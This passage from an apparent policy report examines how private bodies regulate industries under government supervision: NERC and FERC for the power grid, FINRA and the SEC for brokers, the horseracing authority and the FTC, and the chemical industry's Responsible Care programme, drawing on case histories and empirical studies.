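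The American and Canadian governments appointed the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. Its report, *August 14th Blackout*, lists seven violations of NERC's rules that NERC had identified. The table shows the main rules at issue and what went wrong.

| NERC rule | What it required | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 4, Section A | Equipment that alerts operators to important changes on the grid | FirstEnergy's equipment didn't alert its operators, so they didn't know they had to act |
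| Policy 2, Section B | Managing reserves of reactive power, which supports voltage | FirstEnergy failed to do this, and voltage in the Cleveland–Akron area was vulnerable |
| Policy 2, Section A | Running the grid so that losing any one part can't start a cascade, and readjusting within 30 minutes after a loss | FirstEnergy lost several lines and didn't respond, so each new failure hit a weaker system |
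| Policy 5, Section A | Warning neighbours of an actual or expected emergency | Operators who hadn't noticed the emergency couldn't warn anyone about it |
| Policy 9 | Regional coordinators must monitor their own area and the areas around it | The Midwest coordinator's computer model had no live data on a line in a neighbouring area, which weakened the help it could give |

NERC had no power to enforce any of these rules, and the rules and their oversight were also weak. Some rules were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as allowing its own inadequate practices. The regional council responsible for Ohio never independently reviewed the company's voltage limits. NERC's audits were irregular and incomplete, and utilities didn't have to act on the results. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of detection (p) was low and penalties were close to zero. A large fine alone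 would have changed little, because auditors seldom looked at the right things. The task force concluded that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted" the start of the blackout, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger claim.

FERC had already been relying on NERC's judgement. Before it approved the Midwest coordinator, it asked NERC whether the proposed arrangements would be reliable enough, and NERC gave a provisional yes. NERC audited the arrangements in late 2002, but some of the auditors' recommendations had still not been fully carried out when the task force reported in April 2004. Federal law gave FERC no authority over reliability as such, though after the blackout, in December 2003, it did order FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of Ohio's grid, according to FERC's web page *Power Blackout*.

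Ontario had made NERC's rules enforceable in May 2002, but it still lost power because the failure began in Ohio. On a shared grid, one government's enforcement can't protect its residents from failures at companies outside its jurisdiction.

Congress adopted the industry's text almost word for word in August 2005, two years after the blackout. Enforcement began in June 2007, almost ten years after NERC's panel had asked for it. The threat of regulation can take years to become an enforceable rule, even when the industry supports the rule and an accident has made the need obvious.

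### From a draft rule to a penalty

The new law, Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, required FERC to certify one private organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in July 2006. By then, NERC had rewritten its guides and policies as measurable standards, and FERC considered 107 of them. In March 2007, it approved 83 and asked for more information about the other 24. The approved standards became enforceable on 18 June, though FERC ordered changes to 56 of them.

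A new standard starts with a request, which may come from a company, another interested party or FERC. NERC appoints a team of experts to write a draft. Ten groups, including power producers, transmission operators and large customers, then vote on it. It normally needs a two-thirds majority to pass. If NERC's board also approves the draft, it goes to FERC.

FERC can approve a proposed standard or return it, but can't write the text. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but doesn't have to presume NERC is right. By 2025 it had returned only three standards. More often, it approves a flawed standard and separately orders NERC to improve it, so that companies have to follow the approved version in the meantime.

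NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional bodies, which oversee roughly 1,400 companies and public utilities. The regional bodies find violations through audits, spot checks and companies' own reports. When a regional body decides on a penalty, usually in a settlement with the company, NERC files it with FERC. The company then has 30 days to appeal, and FERC can review the penalty on its own initiative. If neither happens, the penalty takes effect.

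Under Section 215, a penalty stands unless FERC acts, so a company gains little if FERC is busy with other priorities. Under a referral system, the same company would escape a penalty if the agency were too busy or timid to pursue it. By 2025 FERC had reheard the whole record of only one case, in which it upheld a $52,000 penalty. The main risk is that a regional body will be lenient, so FERC insists on seeing every violation, even a trivial one. It can also investigate and penalise companies itself.

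The maximum penalty was initially $1 million per violation per day. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised FERC's limit to about $1.58 million, though NERC's guidelines still listed about $1.29 million. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. In one 2009 filing of 564 older, relatively minor violations, 541 carried no fine. The other 23 carried fines of $1,000 to $15,000, totaling $91,000, or about $160 per violation across the whole filing. A company facing fines that small would probably worry more about the cost of fixing the problem and documenting the repair.

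Large penalties follow major failures, such as the February 2008 blackout over which Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million. An engineer there had disabled a second level of protection on the grid without telling the control room. Because penalties range from nothing to $25 million, regulators have the intermediate sanctions in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid that the NRC largely lacked at Peach Bottom. The wide range also means that the maximum penalty is a poor guide to what a company pays for an ordinary violation.

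### Too much paper for small violations

Paperwork nearly overwhelmed the enforcement system in its first two years. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the regional bodies treated them all with the same rigour. Even a minor violation settled without a fine required the settlement agreement, further documents repeating its terms, the original report or audit, a plan for fixing the problem and proof that the company had carried it out. Companies of the same type also faced the same audit checks, whatever their size or importance to the grid.

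FERC was partly responsible for the growing queue. At first it asked to see settlements only for information, but in April 2008 it decided to examine them as closely as disputed cases. Later that year it told the regional bodies to supply more detail, including the length of each violation in days. Both demands were reasonable for a new system that was not yet trusted, but they lengthened the queue, and staff who were documenting old violations had less time for current ones.

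In October 2009, NERC made its first attempt to clear the backlog by filing 564 violations together. FERC accepted the filing, said that paperwork should be proportionate to the seriousness of the violation, and encouraged NERC to think of parking and speeding tickets. NERC tried several shorter formats before settling in 2011 on one called "Find, Fix, Track and Report", in which a company that had already corrected a low-risk problem got a short spreadsheet entry and no penalty. FERC approved the format with conditions in 2012 and later extended it to some moderate risks.

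In 2015, NERC extended the approach to the whole programme. Regional bodies now assess how much harm each company could do and plan their audits accordingly. They can treat minimal-risk violations as "compliance exceptions", which companies must correct but don't face formal enforcement action for. Some companies with good internal controls are allowed to log such problems themselves.

FERC has limited this discretion. It required a formal review of a company's controls before the company could keep its own log, and it made NERC publish the exceptions. In 2017 it refused to let NERC stop publishing the self-logged ones. In 2022 it rejected a package of changes that would have eliminated the minimum frequency of audits for the most important grid operators and replaced monthly reports of minor violations with periodic samples. FERC said the changes would have removed much of NERC's enforcement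 from FERC's review.

The reforms made cases easier to process, but the system was still slow. The average age of violations was 11.9 months in 2012 and 11.2 months in 2013. That delay alone does little to weaken deterrence, because at a 10% discount rate, a penalty that arrives after eleven months loses less than a tenth of its value. The greater danger of a backlog is that staff are distracted and faults go unrepaired.

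### Ordering a new standard

FERC can't write a standard, but Section 215 lets it order NERC to produce one on a particular subject, and FERC's regulations let it set a deadline. It has ordered standards on solar storms, physical attacks and the security of equipment suppliers. NERC can't refuse to act, but it may choose a different solution if that solution works as well as the one FERC suggests.

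Writing and revising standards took longer than either side had planned. In 2007, NERC expected to write most standards within 12 months and difficult ones within 15, but the average was 21.7 months. By 2010, NERC had dealt with only about 15% of the more than 330 changes that FERC had ordered three years earlier. Industry experts complained that the work took them away from their jobs, and trade associations objected that FERC's detailed orders left little room for NERC's expertise.

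FERC was also worried about the voting, because the companies that vote on a standard are largely those that will have to comply with it. In one project, their votes had delayed a change indefinitely. FERC ordered NERC to find a way around such deadlocks. Under a rule that FERC approved in 2011, NERC's board can call a new vote that needs only 60% approval, or have a draft prepared without the usual process. The board didn't invoke the rule until 2024, after companies had repeatedly voted down a draft standard for wind and solar plants. The draft then passed an ordinary vote.

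Making the rules enforceable may have slowed the writing of new ones. A company that votes for a strict standard can ignore it later if it is voluntary, but risks fines if it is enforceable. NERC acknowledged in 2024 that the wish to avoid compliance risk can stall its work. It proposed a grace period after certain new standards take effect, so that companies could learn to apply them without fear of penalties.

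The most harmful delay concerned cold weather. Freezing temperatures disrupted power supplies in the southwestern states in 2011. NERC began work on a standard but stopped after one of its committees ranked extreme weather a low priority and judged the existing voluntary guidelines adequate. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". Cold spells strained the grid again in 2014 and 2018. By 2019, a third of the power station owners and operators in one survey still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021, operators in Texas and nearby states had to cut off customers on a scale unprecedented in the United States to keep the grid from collapsing, and hundreds of people died.

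NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards four months later, ten years after the first warning. It had started the project before the disaster, after the 2018 event. FERC could have ordered a standard at any point in that decade. FERC approved NERC's second set in 2023 but demanded changes. As submitted, it gave owners five years to protect existing power stations and set no deadline for some repairs. It also let owners declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons, with no one to check the claim.

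The cold-weather case is a useful test because NERC already had government enforcement as a backstop. FERC could punish a company for breaking an approved standard, but not for ignoring a guideline. Where NERC chose guidelines, companies were in much the same position as before 2007.

### Did enforcement make the grid more reliable?

A simple count of large blackouts shows little change after enforcement began in 2007. NERC lists five between 1965 and 2003, or about one every eight years from 1965 to 2007. First and Faugust identify two major cascading blackouts since then, in Florida in 2008 and in the Southwest in 2011. The earlier rate would have produced about two in the 18 years to 2025.

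The count is too crude to show that enforcement failed. Neither list is a complete record, and starting the first period with a blackout makes the earlier rate look higher than it was. The count treats all blackouts alike, although none since has been as large as the one in 2003. It also leaves out the Texas disaster, in which operators shut off power deliberately. With so few events, even a large improvement could easily go unnoticed.

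The record on trees is more encouraging. Trees touching power lines contributed to the 2003 blackout and other major blackouts in the decade before it. An enforceable standard now requires companies to manage the vegetation around their lines, and no tree-related failure since has caused a cascade. The most severe of these failures, in 2007, affected about 40,000 customers and did not spread beyond one neighbouring system. First and Faugust allow that this might be luck. But the standard targets the specific cause of failure that has stopped producing large blackouts, which makes it more likely that the standard helped.

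Enforcement did less to fix another problem from 2003, which was that operators didn't know the condition of their own grid. Investigators found the same problem in 2008 and 2011. It is easier to check whether a company has trimmed its trees than whether its operators will understand an unfamiliar emergency.

Other changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the law. NERC turned its policies into 90 measurable standards in 2004, when compliance was still voluntary, and clearer rules could have improved behaviour on their own. Every utility had also seen what happened to FirstEnergy, and may have become more careful as a result. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) assessed progress on the lessons of the blackout nine months before anyone could be fined. Since then, wind and solar power have grown and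 extreme weather has put new strains on the grid, so companies might be running it better even if the blackout rate has held steady.

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) points out that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts, and that nobody can guarantee there will be none. FERC has also struggled to measure how much its system reduces them. In 2014, it said it was difficult to gauge how much the streamlined enforcement programme directly benefited reliability. Ten years later, it ordered NERC to develop a full set of measures for judging NERC's standards and enforcement.

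## Stockbrokers: an industry body supervised by the SEC

NERC's designers borrowed from the securities industry, where private bodies have disciplined American stockbrokers under federal supervision since the 1930s. The main one today is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. Firms that deal with the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself. FINRA has more power over its members than INPO has over nuclear plants, and some brokers have argued in court that a private corporation may not hold that much power.

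### How the SEC supervises FINRA

Congress created the SEC in 1934 but left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and in 1939 those brokers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept "behind the door", which he hoped it would never have to use. According to a Cato Institute commentary on proposals to copy FINRA for AI, self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private bodies' decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

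Until 1983, a broker could stay out of the NASD and answer only to the SEC. These were the dealers the SEC so rarely inspected in Braithwaite's comparison. Congress then made membership compulsory, which ended their free riding. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

Members fund FINRA, which might make it reluctant to upset them. The make-up of its board is a partial safeguard. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) counts 12 public governors, who can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

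FINRA submits its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a rule but can extend the process to 240 days. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though Thomas says it rarely does. If FINRA fails to enforce a rule, the SEC can investigate and punish the broker directly. The SEC can also remove FINRA's board members for cause or end FINRA's role as a regulator.

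### One case from complaint to court

FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and risky firms more often. It also learns of violations from customers and from firms, which must report why they dismiss a broker. John Saad, a regional director at a brokerage in Atlanta, lost his job in 2006 after claiming expenses for a business trip he never took.

FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint against Saad in September 2007. Most brokers settle at this stage by accepting a penalty without admitting the charges. Saad fought the case before a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel barred him from the industry in August 2008. He appealed to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry, and it upheld the bar in October 2009.

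The case next went to the SEC, which reviews FINRA's decisions afresh and can reduce a penalty but not increase it. The SEC upheld the bar in May 2010, and Saad appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Saad v. SEC* (2013), nearly six years after the complaint, the court ruled that the SEC had failed to consider several points in his favour. The court sent the case back to the SEC and didn't finally uphold the bar until 2020.

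Few cases last that long. The two stages inside FINRA took about two years, fairly ordinary for a contested case, though a complicated one can take longer. For example, FINRA filed a complaint against Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, in August 2019, and its hearing panel didn't decide the case until March 2022.

The effect of these delays on deterrence depends on which penalties are suspended during an appeal. An appeal within FINRA suspends the penalty. An appeal to the SEC suspends a fine, but under FINRA's rules a bar or an expulsion takes effect unless the SEC suspends it. Saad was therefore barred from the industry for most of the years his appeals took.

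### Why brokers fear expulsion

FINRA rarely expels firms, its most severe penalty for them. Its published statistics for 2020 show about 800 new disciplinary actions and $57 million in fines. It barred roughly 250 people that year but expelled only two of its roughly 3,400 member firms, compared with 16 in 2018. It also referred more than 900 cases of suspected fraud or insider trading to the SEC and other authorities. Many suspects in such cases are company executives or investors, whom FINRA can't punish because they aren't members.

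Expulsion is a strong sanction because a brokerage can't legally deal with the public without belonging to FINRA, so an expelled firm has to close that business. A utility that left INPO would face trouble with its insurer but would keep its federal licence. FINRA can also bar the people responsible, and other member firms then can't employ them without special permission.

FINRA's fines also depend on the threat of expulsion. The NASD expelled Fiero Brothers and fined it $1 million, but the firm didn't pay. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money. A firm that wants to stay in business will pay its fines, because FINRA can expel it if it doesn't. But a fine has much less effect on someone who plans to take customers' money and leave. Even a barred broker may still be able to sell insurance under a state licence.

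### The missing odd eighths

The NASD used to run the Nasdaq stock market and police the dealers who traded on it. A Nasdaq dealer quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and earned the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s, dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. Competition should have pushed the spread on many popular shares down to one eighth, or 12.5 cents.

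In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. When dealers use only even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would therefore lose at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Shares of comparable companies on the New York exchanges traded at the full range of eighths, and neither trading volume nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the difference. Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers might be colluding, but had no direct evidence of an agreement.

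Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris, examines how the dealers responded. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Amgen suddenly started using odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Ordinary business costs probably would not fall that far overnight because of a newspaper article.

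The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, using recordings of dealers' telephone calls. In a 1996 report on the NASD and the Nasdaq market, the SEC concluded that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured those who broke it. The SEC also found that the NASD had seen signs of the convention by 1990 but hadn't investigated properly. The NASD had been lax about making dealers honour their quoted prices and report trades on time, but had energetically pursued traders whose rapid small orders cost the dealers money. The SEC blamed the dealers' influence inside the NASD for these failures. It censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on policing the market. The NASD also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary.

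The NASD bears most of the blame, because it had the warning signs and the duty to act on them. But the SEC had supervised the NASD for more than fifty years, and two academics still discovered the pattern before it did. After that, the SEC was able to reform the NASD, which the NRC couldn't have done with INPO. The dealers' largest payment was about $1 billion, to settle investors' lawsuits. In 1999 the SEC settled its own cases against 28 firms for penalties of about $26 million.

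### Madoff and Stanford

In December 2008, Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed that he had been paying his investment clients with other clients' money. Two months later, the SEC accused Allen Stanford of selling billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. Both men owned brokerages that FINRA and the NASD had examined for years. FINRA's board appointed a committee to find out what its examiners had missed. The committee, led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit agency, published the *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee* in September 2009.

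The committee found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff doubted that FINRA had authority over certificates issued by a foreign bank, and they didn't properly investigate whether the business was a fraud. The matter ended with a $10,000 fine over misleading sales literature. The committee was more forgiving about Madoff. It said examiners had come across several facts that they should have pursued, at least with hindsight, but it noted that FINRA had no authority over investment advisers. This only partly excuses FINRA, because Madoff ran the fraud inside the same company as the brokerage that FINRA was examining.

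The SEC did have authority over investment advisers, and it did no better. Its inspector general reported in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. SEC staff had examined or investigated his business several times but had never checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place. SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. The inspector general reported in 2010 that their colleagues in enforcement made no serious effort to investigate until 2005, partly because the office preferred cases it could finish quickly.

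Both bodies failed in both cases. The SEC's examiners had done much of the detection in Stanford's case, but the chance that the agency would act (a in the deterrence condition) was very low. FINRA could have expelled either man's brokerage, but that power was of no use while its staff weren't looking for fraud. In 2009, FINRA set up an office to detect fraud and refer cases. It also asked Congress for authority over investment advisers but didn't get it.

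### Expelling a broker before the SEC has looked

Alpine Securities complained that FINRA had too much power, whereas the Nasdaq and Madoff cases were about a private body doing too little. The firm relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which courts derive from the Constitution. Under that doctrine, a private body may use government power only if it is subordinate to a public agency that supervises it.

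National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) traces the dispute to 2022, when FINRA sanctioned Alpine for breaking its rules. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to stop the conduct. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of violating the order to stop and started an expedited proceeding that could expel it almost at once. Alpine sued to block that proceeding, arguing that FINRA was either a private body with too little supervision or a part of the government whose officers had not been properly appointed. Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* reports that the trial court refused to step in, partly because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions.

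The D.C. Circuit partly disagreed on 22 November 2024. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA can't expel a member on its own, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). FINRA must wait until the SEC has fully reviewed the merits of the expulsion, or until the deadline for seeking review has passed. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force Alpine to close its trading business, which a later victory at the SEC couldn't undo, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains. FINRA's proceeding could otherwise continue for now, as Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* points out.

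This was a preliminary ruling about one firm, and it didn't affect FINRA's power to fine and suspend members. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. The D.C. Circuit also didn't decide whether FINRA's officers need a government appointment, and opponents have since raised that question elsewhere. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, describes a brief that his organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, filed in another case that summer, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The foundation argues that FINRA enforces federal law, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause should govern who may run it. If a court agreed, Congress would have to restructure FINRA's leadership, regardless of the SEC's powers over FINRA.

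### The horseracing authority

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a newer private regulator, has had more trouble in court. In 2020, Congress recognised this nonprofit corporation as the body that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Congress modelled the law on the Maloney Act but gave the supervising agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), much less power than the SEC has.

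At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule was bad. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it couldn't question the authority's choice. In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this put the private body above the agency. Congress quickly amended the law to let the FTC cancel, add to or change the authority's rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making arrangement have upheld it.

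They disagree about enforcement. The authority and its contractor can investigate horse owners, search stables, demand records and impose fines, and the authority can ask a court to stop a violation. A person it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then ask the FTC to review the decision, but the punishment usually stays in force in the meantime. One veterinarian left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Investigators fined him $5,000 and banned him from practising for 14 months, though nobody claimed he had tried to use it on a horse. The judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

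In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit on 11 June that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional because it could use them without the FTC's approval. He thought a review at the end was too late. He compared the authority to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop and fine speeding drivers. The club enforces the law even if the mayor can cancel a fine later. Many people also settle, so the FTC never reviews their cases, and it has no role when the authority sues to stop a violation.

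The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the same powers in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). It reasoned that the FTC can use its new power over the rules to control enforcement, for example by forbidding overly broad demands for records, and perhaps by requiring the authority to get permission before suing. Duncan replied that Congress gave these powers to the authority, and an agency can't take them back by writing a rule. The courts mainly disagree about whether it is enough that the FTC could take control, as the Sixth Circuit held, or whether the law itself must put the agency in control, as the Fifth held.

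The horseracing authority also argued that courts had accepted FINRA's similar role. Duncan answered that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors and end its role as a regulator. The FTC has none of these powers over the authority. Duncan took no position on whether FINRA is constitutional, but his comparison suggests that FINRA is more likely than the authority to survive a constitutional challenge, because the SEC can take over its work.

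The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* has not settled the matter. The Court allowed a private company to calculate telephone companies' contributions to a public fund because a federal agency could revise the figures before they took effect. It then told the appeals courts to reconsider their horseracing cases. The Sixth Circuit again upheld enforcement, and the Fifth again struck it down. The Eighth Circuit, which had sided with the Sixth in 2024, had not ruled again by the summer of 2026.

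The Fifth Circuit suspended its June ruling while the litigation continued, so in July the authority was still operating in most of the country, though not in Louisiana or West Virginia. Oklahoma and other challengers had asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The Justice Department responded on 28 August with *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), before the justices had decided whether to take the case.

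### The price of more review

A private body's powers are easier to defend in court if the agency must approve its most serious penalties before they take effect, but the approval takes time. Suppose a brokerage collects $3 million a year from an illegal fee. If the SEC needs 18 months to review its expulsion, the firm can collect another $4.5 million from customers. The firm may have to repay the money, but could have spent it by then.

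Expelling a firm immediately also has a cost. If the firm is worth $50 million and one expulsion in ten is a mistake, immediate expulsion destroys an average of $5 million of legitimate business. With these made-up figures, that is about equal to the cost of waiting. Waiting makes more sense if the private body often gets things wrong, and less if the member could do serious harm in the meantime, so 18 months could be far too long for a body that polices physical safety.

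The delay need not apply to every decision. The horseracing authority had published 3,307 rulings by June 2026, about four years after its first programme began, which is a little over 800 a year. If an FTC official spent a day on each, the work would occupy about four people. Reviewing ordinary penalties is therefore feasible, at least at that scale. Approving every search would be harder, because investigators may need to act before somebody moves the evidence.

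The Cato Institute commentary recommends fixed deadlines for agency review, and rules set in advance about what a company may do while it appeals. Electricity regulation already has a similar deadline, since a NERC penalty takes effect unless the company appeals or FERC intervenes within 30 days. A deadline limits delay, but it also limits the time agency staff have to notice a mistake. If they routinely let the deadline pass without acting, the agency legally controls the private body but makes few of the decisions.

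## Chemicals: a safety programme with no sanctions

In October 1989, American chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), made it a condition of membership. A chemical company that neglected the codes risked little more than embarrassment, whereas a brokerage that breaks FINRA's rules can lose its right to deal with the public. No public authority enforced the codes, though the companies still had to obey environmental and workplace law. Many chemical makers never joined the association, and federal law requires both members and non-members to report their toxic releases. Researchers could therefore compare the two groups, which they couldn't do with INPO.

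### From Bhopal to the codes

The Bhopal disaster of 1984 was the worst of several accidents that turned Americans against the chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The large firms therefore wanted the whole industry to improve, and they also hoped to prevent new laws.

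Responsible Care has ten guiding principles. At first it also had six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered emergency planning with the surrounding community, pollution prevention, the safety of chemical processes, employees' health, distribution, and customers' safe use of products.

The codes specified what companies had to organise, but set no measurable targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

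### Why the association didn't punish members

Each member graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, members at first had no deadline for carrying out the codes, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of King and Lenox's study.

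Besides facing antitrust limits on private penalties, the association had its own reasons to be lenient. It existed mainly to protect the industry's interests in Washington, it depended on members' dues, and executives of member companies sat on its board. If it had expelled a company, it would have lost that company's dues, while the company could have kept making chemicals and still benefited from much of the association's lobbying.

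The association relied on peer pressure instead. Chief executives met regularly, and those from leading firms pressed those from slower firms to do more. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow companies to one of its committees. Nash reports that some companies were said to have resigned under this pressure. The private sanction (S) in the deterrence condition was therefore little more than peer pressure, which a company could avoid by leaving.

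### How members' pollution compared

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the emissions that factories report. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members of Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

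The inventory includes both food colouring and phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, so total weight would be a poor measure of harm. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amounts at which the EPA requires companies to report a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol.

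They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, on a standardised scale. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

Large companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to join. So were companies with familiar names. King and Lenox measured familiarity by asking business students which companies they recognised. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than similar firms and those in the dirtier branches of the industry were also more likely to join. This is the pattern adverse selection would produce.

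The main test compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved after 1990, allowing for each company's starting score, size, branch of industry, public visibility and concentration on chemicals. Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year. This gap is modest, since a company's score typically moved by about 0.4 points from one year to the next. The gap was smaller when comparing individual plants, at 0.021 points, but either gap would rarely arise by chance.

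A second test compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between the companies that joined and the rest. Members still improved more slowly than non-members, by an estimated 0.07 points a year, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. The test could detect an effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it hadn't speeded it up. The 95% confidence interval supports them, since it runs from members improving 0.15 points a year more slowly to 0.01 points faster, though the estimate for individual plants is more compatible with a benefit.

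The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. From 1990, the non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members' by turning outside critics' attention to non-members. New environmental rules could also have affected the two groups differently.

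### Selection and free riding

Members' slow progress could be due to the kind of company that joined or to what companies did after joining. Suppose non-members cut their pollution by 6% a year and members by 4%. The programme's effect depends on how much members would have cut without it, which these figures don't show. If members had older plants that were harder to clean up, they might have managed only 4% anyway, and the programme did nothing. If they could have managed 6% but relaxed once membership had quietened their critics, the programme did harm. They might even have managed only 3% on their own, in which case the programme helped.

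King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, which is some evidence for the first explanation. Controlling for a company's starting score deals with part of the problem, but improving may still be harder for one company than for another with the same score. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and so looked dirtier than they were.

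The free-riding explanation holds only if the badge protected companies from outside pressure, and some evidence suggests it did. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had set up its programme. King and Lenox argue that chemical makers wanted to protect their reputation, and could do that by changing what people thought of them. Fishermen's rules, by contrast, have to protect the fish, because fishermen who overfish soon catch less.

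In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two explanations. They needed an instrument, something that made a plant's owner more likely to join but didn't itself affect the plant's pollution. For companies with several plants, they used the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care takes less extra work, because Dow must do some of it anyway. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. A second instrument was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

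An early version of the study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership didn't reduce pollution per employee, and in some calculations raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. Correcting for selection mattered because the companies that joined were mostly ones that found pollution harder to cut. The final version, with 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

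These results favour free riding over selection as the reason the programme failed, since members did no better even after the correction. But the method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it to clean up in Louisiana, which is a strong assumption to make about plants with the same owner. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested it statistically, but such tests can miss a problem that all the instruments share. The change from no clear effect to 15.9% is another reason not to rely on the exact figure. Neither version found the reduction in pollution that the code was meant to produce.

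### Accidents

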